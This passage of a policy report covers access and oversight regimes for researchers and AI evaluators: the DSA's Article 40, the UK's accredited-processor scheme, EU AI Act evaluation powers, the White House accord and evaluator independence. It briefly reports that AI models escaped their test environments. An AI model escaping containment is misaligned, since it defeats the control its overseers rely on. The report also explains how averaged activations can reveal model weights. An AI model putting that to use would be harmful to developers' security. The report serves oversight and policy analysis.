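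Outsiders could measure these gaps because anyone can open Instagram and see what the interface leaves out. They won't be able to check internal data this way. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged in November 2026 that researchers will need to cross-check what platforms supply against sources such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*). This is good advice, but two of those sources also come largely from the platforms. Giglietto's discovery is encouraging because it shows that comparing two figures from the same company can reveal an error if different teams produced them for different purposes, though such a comparison would be less likely to reveal deliberate deception.

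### From platform data to model internals

A developer that prepares activations for an approved researcher could easily repeat Facebook's mistake. It might record the wrong layer, run an older version of the model, or silently drop every prompt that its safety filter blocked. Dropping those prompts would be especially misleading in a study of misuse, because they would be the most relevant cases. Independent vetting would not prevent these errors, since they would come from whoever built the tools or ran the host.

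Models are easier to check than records of human behaviour. Nobody can rerun two and a half years of Facebook traffic, but a model should compute almost the same activations given the same prompt and settings. A second body could rerun a random 100 of a researcher's 10,000 prompts and compare the results. If the developer had mishandled 5% of the prompts, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The second body would need its own access to the model, or at least the right to watch the developer's run. Comparing the model's answers with those of the public product would be a weaker test, because different activations can produce identical scores, as they did in the two toy models in the first section.

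Another solution is to have a separate organisation prepare the data instead of the holder. Britain accredits such organisations to process some government data. For a closed model, the organisation would have to work inside the developer's systems or host a copy of the model.

The methods for protecting platform data work less well for model weights. The noise added to the Facebook dataset would have kept protecting individual users even if someone had leaked it. Noise can't protect weights in the same way, because enough noise to stop a stolen model from working would also ruin most research on it. A thief can also run stolen weights, unlike a dataset, so a coordinator can reasonably let some researchers download platform data but not the weights of a dangerous closed model.

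Privacy should be simpler to handle in research on model internals than in research on platform data. Much of the paperwork under Article 40 exists to protect the platform's users. A researcher who records activations on invented test questions needs no user data, so a vetting body could concentrate on security and misuse.

Article 40 already applies to one AI company, OpenAI. The EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it now includes search and the DSA has no category for AI services. Researchers can therefore apply for internal data that OpenAI holds about ChatGPT. Which data this covers is unclear, partly because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by interpreting "data" narrowly, as aggregated and predefined datasets.

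Records of how often ChatGPT's safety filters blocked an answer would probably still qualify. Activations are a harder case because those for a new prompt don't exist until someone runs the model, so OpenAI would have to perform an experiment to supply them. OpenAI already holds the weights, but it could object to releasing them on security and trade-secret grounds, and a coordinator would be right to agree. The EU's separate rules on AI models are a more natural basis for access to internals.

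In Social Science One, Facebook kept and hosted the data and supplied the tools, while reviewers from the Social Science Research Council vetted researchers. Noise added to the data to protect privacy largely took the place of output checks, and no outside body had the power to oversee Facebook. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform keeps and prepares the data, and a national coordinator vets researchers and sets the terms for hosting, tools and what researchers may take out. The coordinator oversees the researchers' access, and the European Commission enforces the platform's duty to provide it.

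## The UK system of accredited researchers and data processors

The British scheme for research on government records separates more of the access tasks than any AI arrangement described so far. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share personal information for research if someone first removes anything that would identify the people in it. The UK Statistics Authority must accredit everyone who prepares or uses the data, as well as each research project. By the end of July 2026 it had accredited 12 processing environments, more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects, according to *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), its consultation on updating the criteria.

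The Act allows public bodies to share data but doesn't require them to, whereas the EU's rules for vetted researchers require platforms to give access. The Act also excludes information that health and adult social care bodies hold for those purposes, so most NHS records reach researchers by other routes.

### Who accredits whom

Data processors are organisations that handle records between the public body and the researcher. The UK Statistics Authority can accredit a processor for preparation (matching, linking and de-identifying records), for provision (storing the de-identified data and giving researchers access), or for both. Its register, *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*, lists 13 processors.

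| Accredited for | Processors |
|---|---|
| Preparation only | Digital Health and Care Wales; Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre; National Records of Scotland; Northern Ireland's census office; Data Access Platform (Office for National Statistics) |
| Provision only | Electronic Data Research and Innovation Service (Scotland); Integrated Data Service and Secure Research Service (both Office for National Statistics) |
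| Both | Health Informatics Centre (Dundee); Northern Ireland's Research Support Unit; SAIL Databank; UK Data Archive; UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration |

Scotland most clearly separates preparing data from providing access. National Records of Scotland and the Edinburgh computing centre prepare data, and the Electronic Data Research and Innovation Service provides access. The three run the Scottish National Safe Haven together, so it depends on all of them. Their accreditations all expire on December 31, 2026, with full reviews due that month, and two of the three have already needed extensions.

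Elsewhere the separation is weaker than the table suggests. Five processors do both jobs, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has separate units for each. ONS is also the executive office of the UK Statistics Authority, so the Authority accredits parts of its own organisation. The Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025) show that an ONS official helped present the assessment of ONS's Data Access Platform.

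The Research Accreditation Panel, which decides on processors, has an independent chair and at least six independent members. Under its terms of reference (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel*, 2026), it publishes its minutes and its reasons for rejecting applications. This makes the conflict of interest easier to spot, though assessors from outside ONS would be better. The appeals process is weaker, because applicants can challenge the panel only over procedure or a similar irregularity, and the panel's chair helps decide the appeal.

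Anyone who receives information under the Act can go to prison for up to two years for disclosing something that identifies a person, if they know the disclosure breaks the rules or are reckless about whether it does. The offence for tax records is stricter, because prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness. Instead, the accused has to prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The Statistics Authority can also withdraw a researcher's accreditation.

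It is hard to tell how often approved users break the rules. The minutes of the panel's March, September and December 2025 meetings record no breach by an accredited researcher. But the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) show that the panel was only then adopting a standard procedure for processors to report major incidents, starting that December. Panel members suggested extending the procedure to researchers, and the secretariat agreed to consider it. UK Biobank, a large health research database whose data breach made news in 2026, is not one of the scheme's accredited processors.

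### From application to released table

ONS runs its Secure Research Service according to the Five Safes, a framework that many secure research environments use. As ONS defines them:

- Safe people are trained and accredited researchers.
- Safe projects are ethical and benefit the public.
- Safe settings are secure systems that researchers use from approved locations.
- Safe data have had identifying details removed.
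- Safe outputs have passed a check that they can't identify anyone.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who did an apprenticeship at 18 earn more at 30 than classmates who didn't. The project needs school records from the education department and earnings data from the tax authority. The researcher first gets personal accreditation, which takes about three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and training*. Applicants must show suitable qualifications or experience, pass a test on handling data safely, sign a declaration and, in most cases, appear on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years and covers later projects.

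Both departments then have to agree to share their records, normally before anyone considers the project for accreditation. The researcher applies through the processor that will host the work. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, three panel members used to consider each application. Under the June 2026 terms, the processor checks the application against a tool that the panel has approved, and the Statistics Authority accredits the project if it complies. The panel asks whether a project has public benefit and analytical merit, is feasible, deals with privacy risks, and has passed an ethical review. The panel decides difficult cases itself, giving each member five working days, and audits the others through periodic reports. This should be faster, but the processor hosting the work now also does much of the vetting.

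Once the data are ready, the researcher analyses them on the processor's system from within the UK. The panel made Dundee's accreditation conditional on monitoring users' locations. A checker must approve any result before the researcher can take it away.

Checking a table mostly means counting. Suppose every number must describe at least ten people. A researcher asks for a table of 68 former apprentices in one town, with 40 in the lowest earnings band, 25 in the middle and 3 at the top. The checker can't release the 3, because neighbours might guess who they are. Deleting that number isn't enough if the total stays, since 68 − 40 − 25 = 3. Merging the top two bands solves the problem, because the table then shows only 40 and 28.

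The checker also needs to know which results have already been released. An earlier table might cover the same 68 people plus one more, with 41 instead of 40 in the lowest band. Subtracting one table from the other would then reveal that the extra person had low earnings, even though each table passes the rule of ten on its own.

The Act also lets the Statistics Authority accredit a reviewer to see protected information before publication and verify a result without making the data public. A similar arrangement for AI would let a second evaluator check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the pace of its research.

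### Joining records without seeing the names

To join the school records to the earnings, someone has to match names and dates of birth. If one body did the whole job, it would end up with a file of named people's schooling and pay. The "trusted third party model" in an early draft of the *Research Code and Accreditation Criteria* allows a public body to give identifiable data to a single accredited organisation. Separated linkage is stricter because it divides the work so that nobody needs the complete file.

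Suppose the education department lists Ann Lee, born on May 3, 1996, as a former apprentice, and the tax authority lists her pay as £31,000. The education department gives her record a random number, E17, and the tax authority gives its record another, T52. Each sends her name, date of birth and number to an indexing body, and sends the number and the rest of her record to a linking body.

The indexing body works out that E17 and T52 belong to the same person and gives that person a new code, P81. It tells the linking body which numbers go with P81, but not the person's name. The linking body joins the two records, deletes the old numbers, and passes on one line with P81, "apprentice" and £31,000. The researcher sees only that line, inside the secure environment. Another project would use different codes, so nobody could join the two projects' files by code alone.

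| Body | Sees names | Sees schooling | Sees pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education department | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tax authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indexing body | Yes | No | No |
| Linking body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher | No | Yes | Yes |

No single body sees all three columns, but if the indexing and linking bodies pool their files, they can trace P81 back to Ann Lee and read her whole record. The education department could also read it with a dishonest researcher's help. It knows her exact grades, and if nobody else has that combination, it can find her line in the joined file without her name. That is a good reason to keep the joined file in the secure environment even after removing the names.

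Mistakes can defeat the separation too. If a department accidentally leaves names in the file for the linking body, that body can see whose records it holds. Wrong matches don't expose anyone like this, but they are harder to notice because the researcher can't see that P81 combines one Ann Lee's schooling with another's pay. If apprentices really earn £4,000 more, and 5% of the links attach a random person's pay, the measured difference falls to about £3,800. Missed matches can distort the results more, since people who change their names or move often are harder to match and may also earn different amounts from other people.

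Missed matches, like Facebook's missing users, are hard for researchers to notice. Indexing bodies can reduce the problem by publishing how many people they matched in each age group and region. Researchers can then see which groups have people missing without learning who those people are.

### Approvals that take years

The best measurements of delay come from health research, most of which falls outside the Act. In *The Road to Hell Winds On*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) counted the paperwork for two studies of heart disease. LAUNCHES linked five national datasets. CHAMPION reused that data and added more, so the team expected it to be simpler.

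| | LAUNCHES | CHAMPION |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed for set-up | 39 | 44 |
| Pages | 345 | 445 |
| Regulators | 11 | 12 |
| Times the team submitted a document | 133 | 143 |
| Time for each approval | 4 to 9 months | 1 to 22 months |
| Time until all the data arrived | 2.5 years | 3 years 4 months |

CHAMPION's approvals took 22 months in total, the same as the slowest single approval. Requiring approval from more bodies makes a very slow approval more likely. If each of 12 regulators independently has a 90% chance of deciding within six months, the chance that all of them do is 28%.

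The pandemic caused some of the delay because regulators prioritized COVID research. Faulty data also contributed, as three of nine extracts lacked fields or details the team had requested, and one correction took 17 months. This is one team's experience and may not be typical.

Two national reviews suggest that the problem is widespread. In 2022, the government-commissioned Goldacre Review recommended moving research on NHS records into a small number of secure environments and replacing overlapping applications with a common form. Cathie Sudlow's review, *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024), found that access was in some respects "slipping backwards" from the progress made during the pandemic. Scientists often waited months or years for health data, according to HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024).

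Fewer figures exist for the Digital Economy Act scheme itself. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reported that many users of secure environments believed access took more than 12 months. This measures their impressions rather than actual times, and they often didn't understand the stages of the process. In March 2025, almost seven years after the research power came fully into force, the panel was still asking for standard figures on how long processors took. The UK Statistics Authority proposed criteria in 2026 that would require processors to set and monitor timescales for preparing data, opening access and checking outputs, and to publish their performance "where appropriate", a qualifier that could let slow processors withhold their figures.

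Other reforms aim to reduce duplication. Processors began piloting a standard project application form in late 2025, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025). At the same meeting, the panel supported a plan to accredit the NHS's secure environments under the Act's framework. But the plan covers only the environments, not researchers or projects, so a team like Taylor's would still need separate project approvals. That team received NHS England data for its third study just under a year after applying, which is better but still slow.

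Researchers also depend on processors continuing to operate. ONS's Integrated Data Service gained accreditation in September 2023, stopped taking unsolicited outside projects in 2025, and was due to close in mid-2026, according to ONS. Outside researchers can still use the Secure Research Service. Their personal accreditation remains valid there, which is an important advantage over a system in which each host vets every researcher again.

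AI developers could copy that part of the scheme fairly easily. If several of them accepted the same accreditation, a researcher would only have to prove their identity, training and independence once, though each developer could still object to a particular project. Taylor and colleagues' experience suggests that the number of bodies matters less than how many of them ask for the same information and how long the slowest one takes.

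### From tables to activations

The UK's rules for outputs are harder to transfer because they work well for tables, which a person can read, but much less well for trained machine-learning models. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reported interviews with 14 secure environments in the UK and 6 abroad. None had mature procedures for releasing trained models, and the manual checks they relied on were probably inadequate.

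Some models contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its records, so anyone who takes the model away takes the records too. Neural networks can also leak data, but a checker who opened the file would see only numbers. Suppose a network's predictions are made with 99% confidence for patients in its training data and only 80% for similar patients who weren't. Someone who knows a person's medical details could enter them and guess from the confidence whether that person was in the study. If the study included only people with HIV, a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

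More recent work has focused on giving checkers better tools. DARE UK (2024), a programme to improve secure research environments, supported SACRO, a project on checking outputs semi-automatically.

The main secret in a closed AI model is its weights. The standard way to protect people in a table is to average over many of them, but averaging a model's activations and scores over many prompts does not hide its weights. In the toy model from the first section, activations of 1 and 2 give "yes" scores of 3 and 6. Dividing the average score, 4.5, by the average activation, 1.5, gives the weight, 3. Requiring each average to cover at least ten prompts, or even 10,000, would not prevent this. With enough different averages, someone could still solve for a whole block of weights in a large model.

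A trained probe carries less risk. In a model whose layers each output 8,000 numbers per token, a simple probe consists of about 8,000 numbers. An 8,000 by 8,000 block of weights contains 64 million, so one probe can't reveal the block. Thousands of probes might reveal much more. Because every output from a model depends on the same weights, a checker would have to track the total released across all researchers, including those who might secretly combine their results.

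The simplest solution is to leave the probe with the host. A hospital researcher usually wants to take a trained model out to use it on new patients, but a probe for a closed model works only on that model's activations. The host could release the probe's error rates and rounded scores, and a checking body could write rules for these outputs fairly quickly. Before allowing a new type of output, the body could collect the same output from an open-weight model and try to rebuild the weights from it. It could then compare the result with the public weights to see exactly how much it had recovered.

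The idea of safe data doesn't transfer well either. School records are still useful for most research once names are removed, but removing a model's dangerous abilities makes it a different model, and researchers may be studying exactly those abilities. Separated linkage is more promising as a way to protect the researcher. A vetting body could keep the researcher's name to itself and send the developer only the approved program, under a code number. This would make it harder for the developer to favour friendly researchers or punish critics, although the developer might sometimes guess who had written a program.

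Under the Digital Economy Act, public bodies keep the original records. Accredited processors host the de-identified copies, supply the tools, check outputs and do much of the project vetting. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers, projects and processors, and oversees the scheme with its Research Accreditation Panel.

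## Who approves the outside evaluators in the EU and the United States

Neither the EU nor the United States yet accredits the organisations that examine frontier AI models, whereas the UK Statistics Authority accredits data processors. The European Commission can send in experts it chooses and fine a company that refuses them access, but as far as the public knows, it has only sent questions. In the United States, six companies have each promised the White House to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. Developers in both places still choose who runs most outside tests of their models.

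### The Commission's power to examine a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying, if the company's own information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

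Source code alone would be of limited use to an evaluator because it doesn't include the weights. The more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make clear that the Commission can request access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can use, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. This goes further than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes architecture.

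The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would protect secret test questions without the engineering that Google's enclave required, but evaluators would have to trust the company to obey. A company that disobeyed would risk a fine if someone found out.

Each Commission request has to specify the technical means and conditions of access. If the Commission ever asks for weights, it will have to decide whether its experts examine them on the company's machines or receive a copy. Examining them on the company's machines would be much safer, because the experts would not have a copy to protect.

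The Commission can find its experts through an open call, a procurement procedure or the scientific panel, whose members it can appoint directly. It may also keep a standing list and choose from it without a new competition. Such a list would be the closest thing to accreditation in either the EU or the United States. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides, and it can end the appointment if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert does not qualify.

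When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. An automatic ban would exclude a large part of a small field, since METR, Redwood Research and SecureBio all worked with at least one developer in 2026. But without one, companies and the public can't easily predict which ties the Commission will tolerate.

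### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

For routine testing, the EU relies mainly on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. According to Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

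That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. For example, a company can skip the outside tests for a smaller, cheaper version of a model it already sells if the new version scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The older model need not have had outside tests either, because any model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the comparison unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception shouldn't excuse the strongest new models, because they score higher than their predecessors.

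The second exception, which is more worrying, lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office. The field is so small that a company might search in good faith and find nobody available, but a company could also avoid outside evaluation by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

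The Code is more specific about access than Charnock and colleagues suggest. It lists activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But evaluators get these only "as appropriate", and companies are supposed to take the security risks into account, so the wording could support either side in a dispute over access to gradients. The Code is clearer about time, giving at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

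It also leaves outside evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Companies must send the AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

Signatories also promise free access for a wider group of evaluators after a model's release. This group can test the strongest version on sale and a version with the fewest safeguards, and can read both versions' chains of thought where these exist. The company may not train on the evaluators' test material without permission or retaliate against those who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These are good terms for researchers who study behaviour, but they don't include access to activations or gradients, so they add little for a university researcher who wants to study a model's internals.

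The company chooses the evaluators in both cases. For the post-release group, it sets and publishes its own selection criteria, whereas under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act a national regulator vets the researchers. For the main evaluations, the qualifications listed in the Code are expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets, none of which concerns who pays the evaluator. The AI Office seems to have recognised this gap. In June 2026, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it invited experts to a workshop on how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has since said that the Commission sent companies guidance on conducting outside evaluations, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

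Officials and journalists disagree about whether outside evaluation is compulsory. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen called it an obligation under the AI Act, while NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as a recommendation. They differ mostly because the Code is voluntary. Signatories have committed to outside evaluation, subject to the two exceptions, and companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. If a company refused to use any outside evaluators, that would test which reading is right.

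### Questions before inspections

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the detailed rules on evaluations followed on August 10, according to its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that was a Saturday, so August 24 seems more likely.

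The European Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24. The questions covered security, monitoring of models after release, and the use of outside evaluators. On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen told journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

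Nothing public suggests that the Commission has evaluated a model itself or demanded access to one. In an open letter, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU lacks the capacity to verify. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes its formal powers as an option for when those discussions fall short. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't use them.

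Staffing may be a more lasting problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is fewer than four for each company that received the safety questions. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a safety unit of 100 and cited the UK's AISI as a model for recruiting technical staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The unit can read companies' answers, but to study a model's internals seriously, it would probably need the outside experts that the law lets it appoint.

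### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

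The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Five days later he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but early descriptions gave it no role in enforcing the accord (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*). In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested a stronger system in which auditors would report to company boards and officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

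On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee will also "aim" to meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

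The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they will audit against, which the companies will write themselves. An early start could be useful if the auditors help to improve weak drafts, but they would later have to judge their own work. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

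Each company will hire its own auditor, and the published commitments include no common auditor or list of approved ones. Anthropic might count METR or Accenture's Faculty as its auditor, both of which it already works with. If the six companies choose different firms with different methods, readers will struggle to compare the results. But a single appointed auditor would be a bottleneck, and its mistakes would affect every company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but similarly warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Having several auditors follow common rules would address both problems.

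| | Commission's own evaluation | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission | The company | The company |
| Access to internals | Whatever suits the evaluation's aims, including weights | Activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" | None specified |
| If a company refuses | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | It must show in another way that it complies with the Act | No legal penalty |
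| Position in early December 2026 | No publicly known evaluation | In use by signatories | Companies hiring auditors |

One important company, Meta, signed the accord but not the Code. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Code.

### Laws to require or license auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. According to NPR, no law yet required outside evaluations or set how extensive they should be when the companies signed the White House accord.

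Some proposals would have the state license private verifiers instead of examining models itself. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have some protection in lawsuits over harm. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted laws for what it calls "independent verification organizations".

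Licensing would let a government use private experts without hiring them all, which matters when even the EU has only 36 people for the job. It would also let the government remove bad verifiers. But if developers can choose among several licensed verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, and legal protection for certified companies makes a lenient certificate more valuable. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to companies, as the Commission can do with its own experts.

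### Standards from the evaluators

Without official rules, evaluators have begun to write their own. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and includes questions that evaluators answer publicly about how they worked and any conflicts of interest.

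OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests to fit, but received only four days. It disclosed these limits and noted that AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as often necessary, the same figure as in the EU's Code. Without the disclosure, readers might have assumed that SecureBio had done a full evaluation.

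But the disclosure didn't get SecureBio any more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. Evaluators could improve their position a little by refusing work that doesn't meet AEF-1's minimum. A company could still hire a less demanding evaluator, but under the EU's Code it would have to explain its choice to the AI Office.

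AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, while *Frontier AI Auditing* covers how much confidence readers should place in the result. In it, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits that cover a whole company as well as its models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the organisation.

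- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of the paper, in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more nonpublic information and less reliance on the company's statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims on trust. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
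- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. It is not yet feasible either.

The access an auditor needs depends on the audit's level and scope. It can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Suppose a company states that it tested every internal model before letting employees use it. An auditor who trusts the company could check the tests it supplies. A more demanding auditor would ask to see the company's own list of models and interview the people who trained them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need evidence that the list is complete, perhaps from an accounting of all the computing power the company used. White-box access to one model would not help the auditor find another that the company had hidden.

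METR's new position inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, because its staff can see internal records and talk to employees. The White House accord doesn't set a level, so two companies could both meet its deadline with audits that deserve very different amounts of trust.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several grades and specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Many of the people behind the paper work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest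 in a larger market for audits. But they are also asking for supervision of their own profession, which makes the proposal more credible.

### Who pays the evaluators

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with those companies, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

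Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it appears to fail the second condition. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not address the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond.

Anthropic's direct payment of Accenture doesn't break the letter's conditions as long as the money doesn't depend on the results. Even then, a contract can influence an evaluator, because the evaluator will usually want it renewed. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Its case for starting quickly is reasonable, but would be stronger if Anthropic set a date for moving to another source of funds.

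METR relies on donors instead. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. This is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, but only about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest in the Accenture partnership in an average year.

METR's reliance on donations has not ended questions about its independence. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both can be true, since an investor in an AI company is not necessarily one of its executives. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies,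 and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff.

The best evidence in METR's favour is its published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. Such ties are also hard to avoid in a specialised field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR says it now has a policy for balancing skills against possible bias. It could go further by keeping staff with close ties to a company off that company's evaluations and publishing which of its large donors own shares in AI companies.

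With a pooled fund, AI companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each company contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%. A company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would also have to stop assessing a company after a set period, so that they didn't become dependent on it.

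These contributions now look modest beside Anthropic's planned investment in the Accenture partnership, which averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in the example. The leading companies could therefore afford a much larger fund. Rotation would be harder, because an evaluator would have to leave after learning one company's systems, and there may be few qualified replacements.

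Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help start the fund. Companies that could stop contributing would keep some influence over it, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Even a well-protected fund could not guarantee access. It could choose an excellent evaluator and pay for a year of work, but the developer could still give that evaluator only four days or refuse to let it see activations. Pooled funding would therefore work best alongside a legal power, like the Commission's, to demand access.

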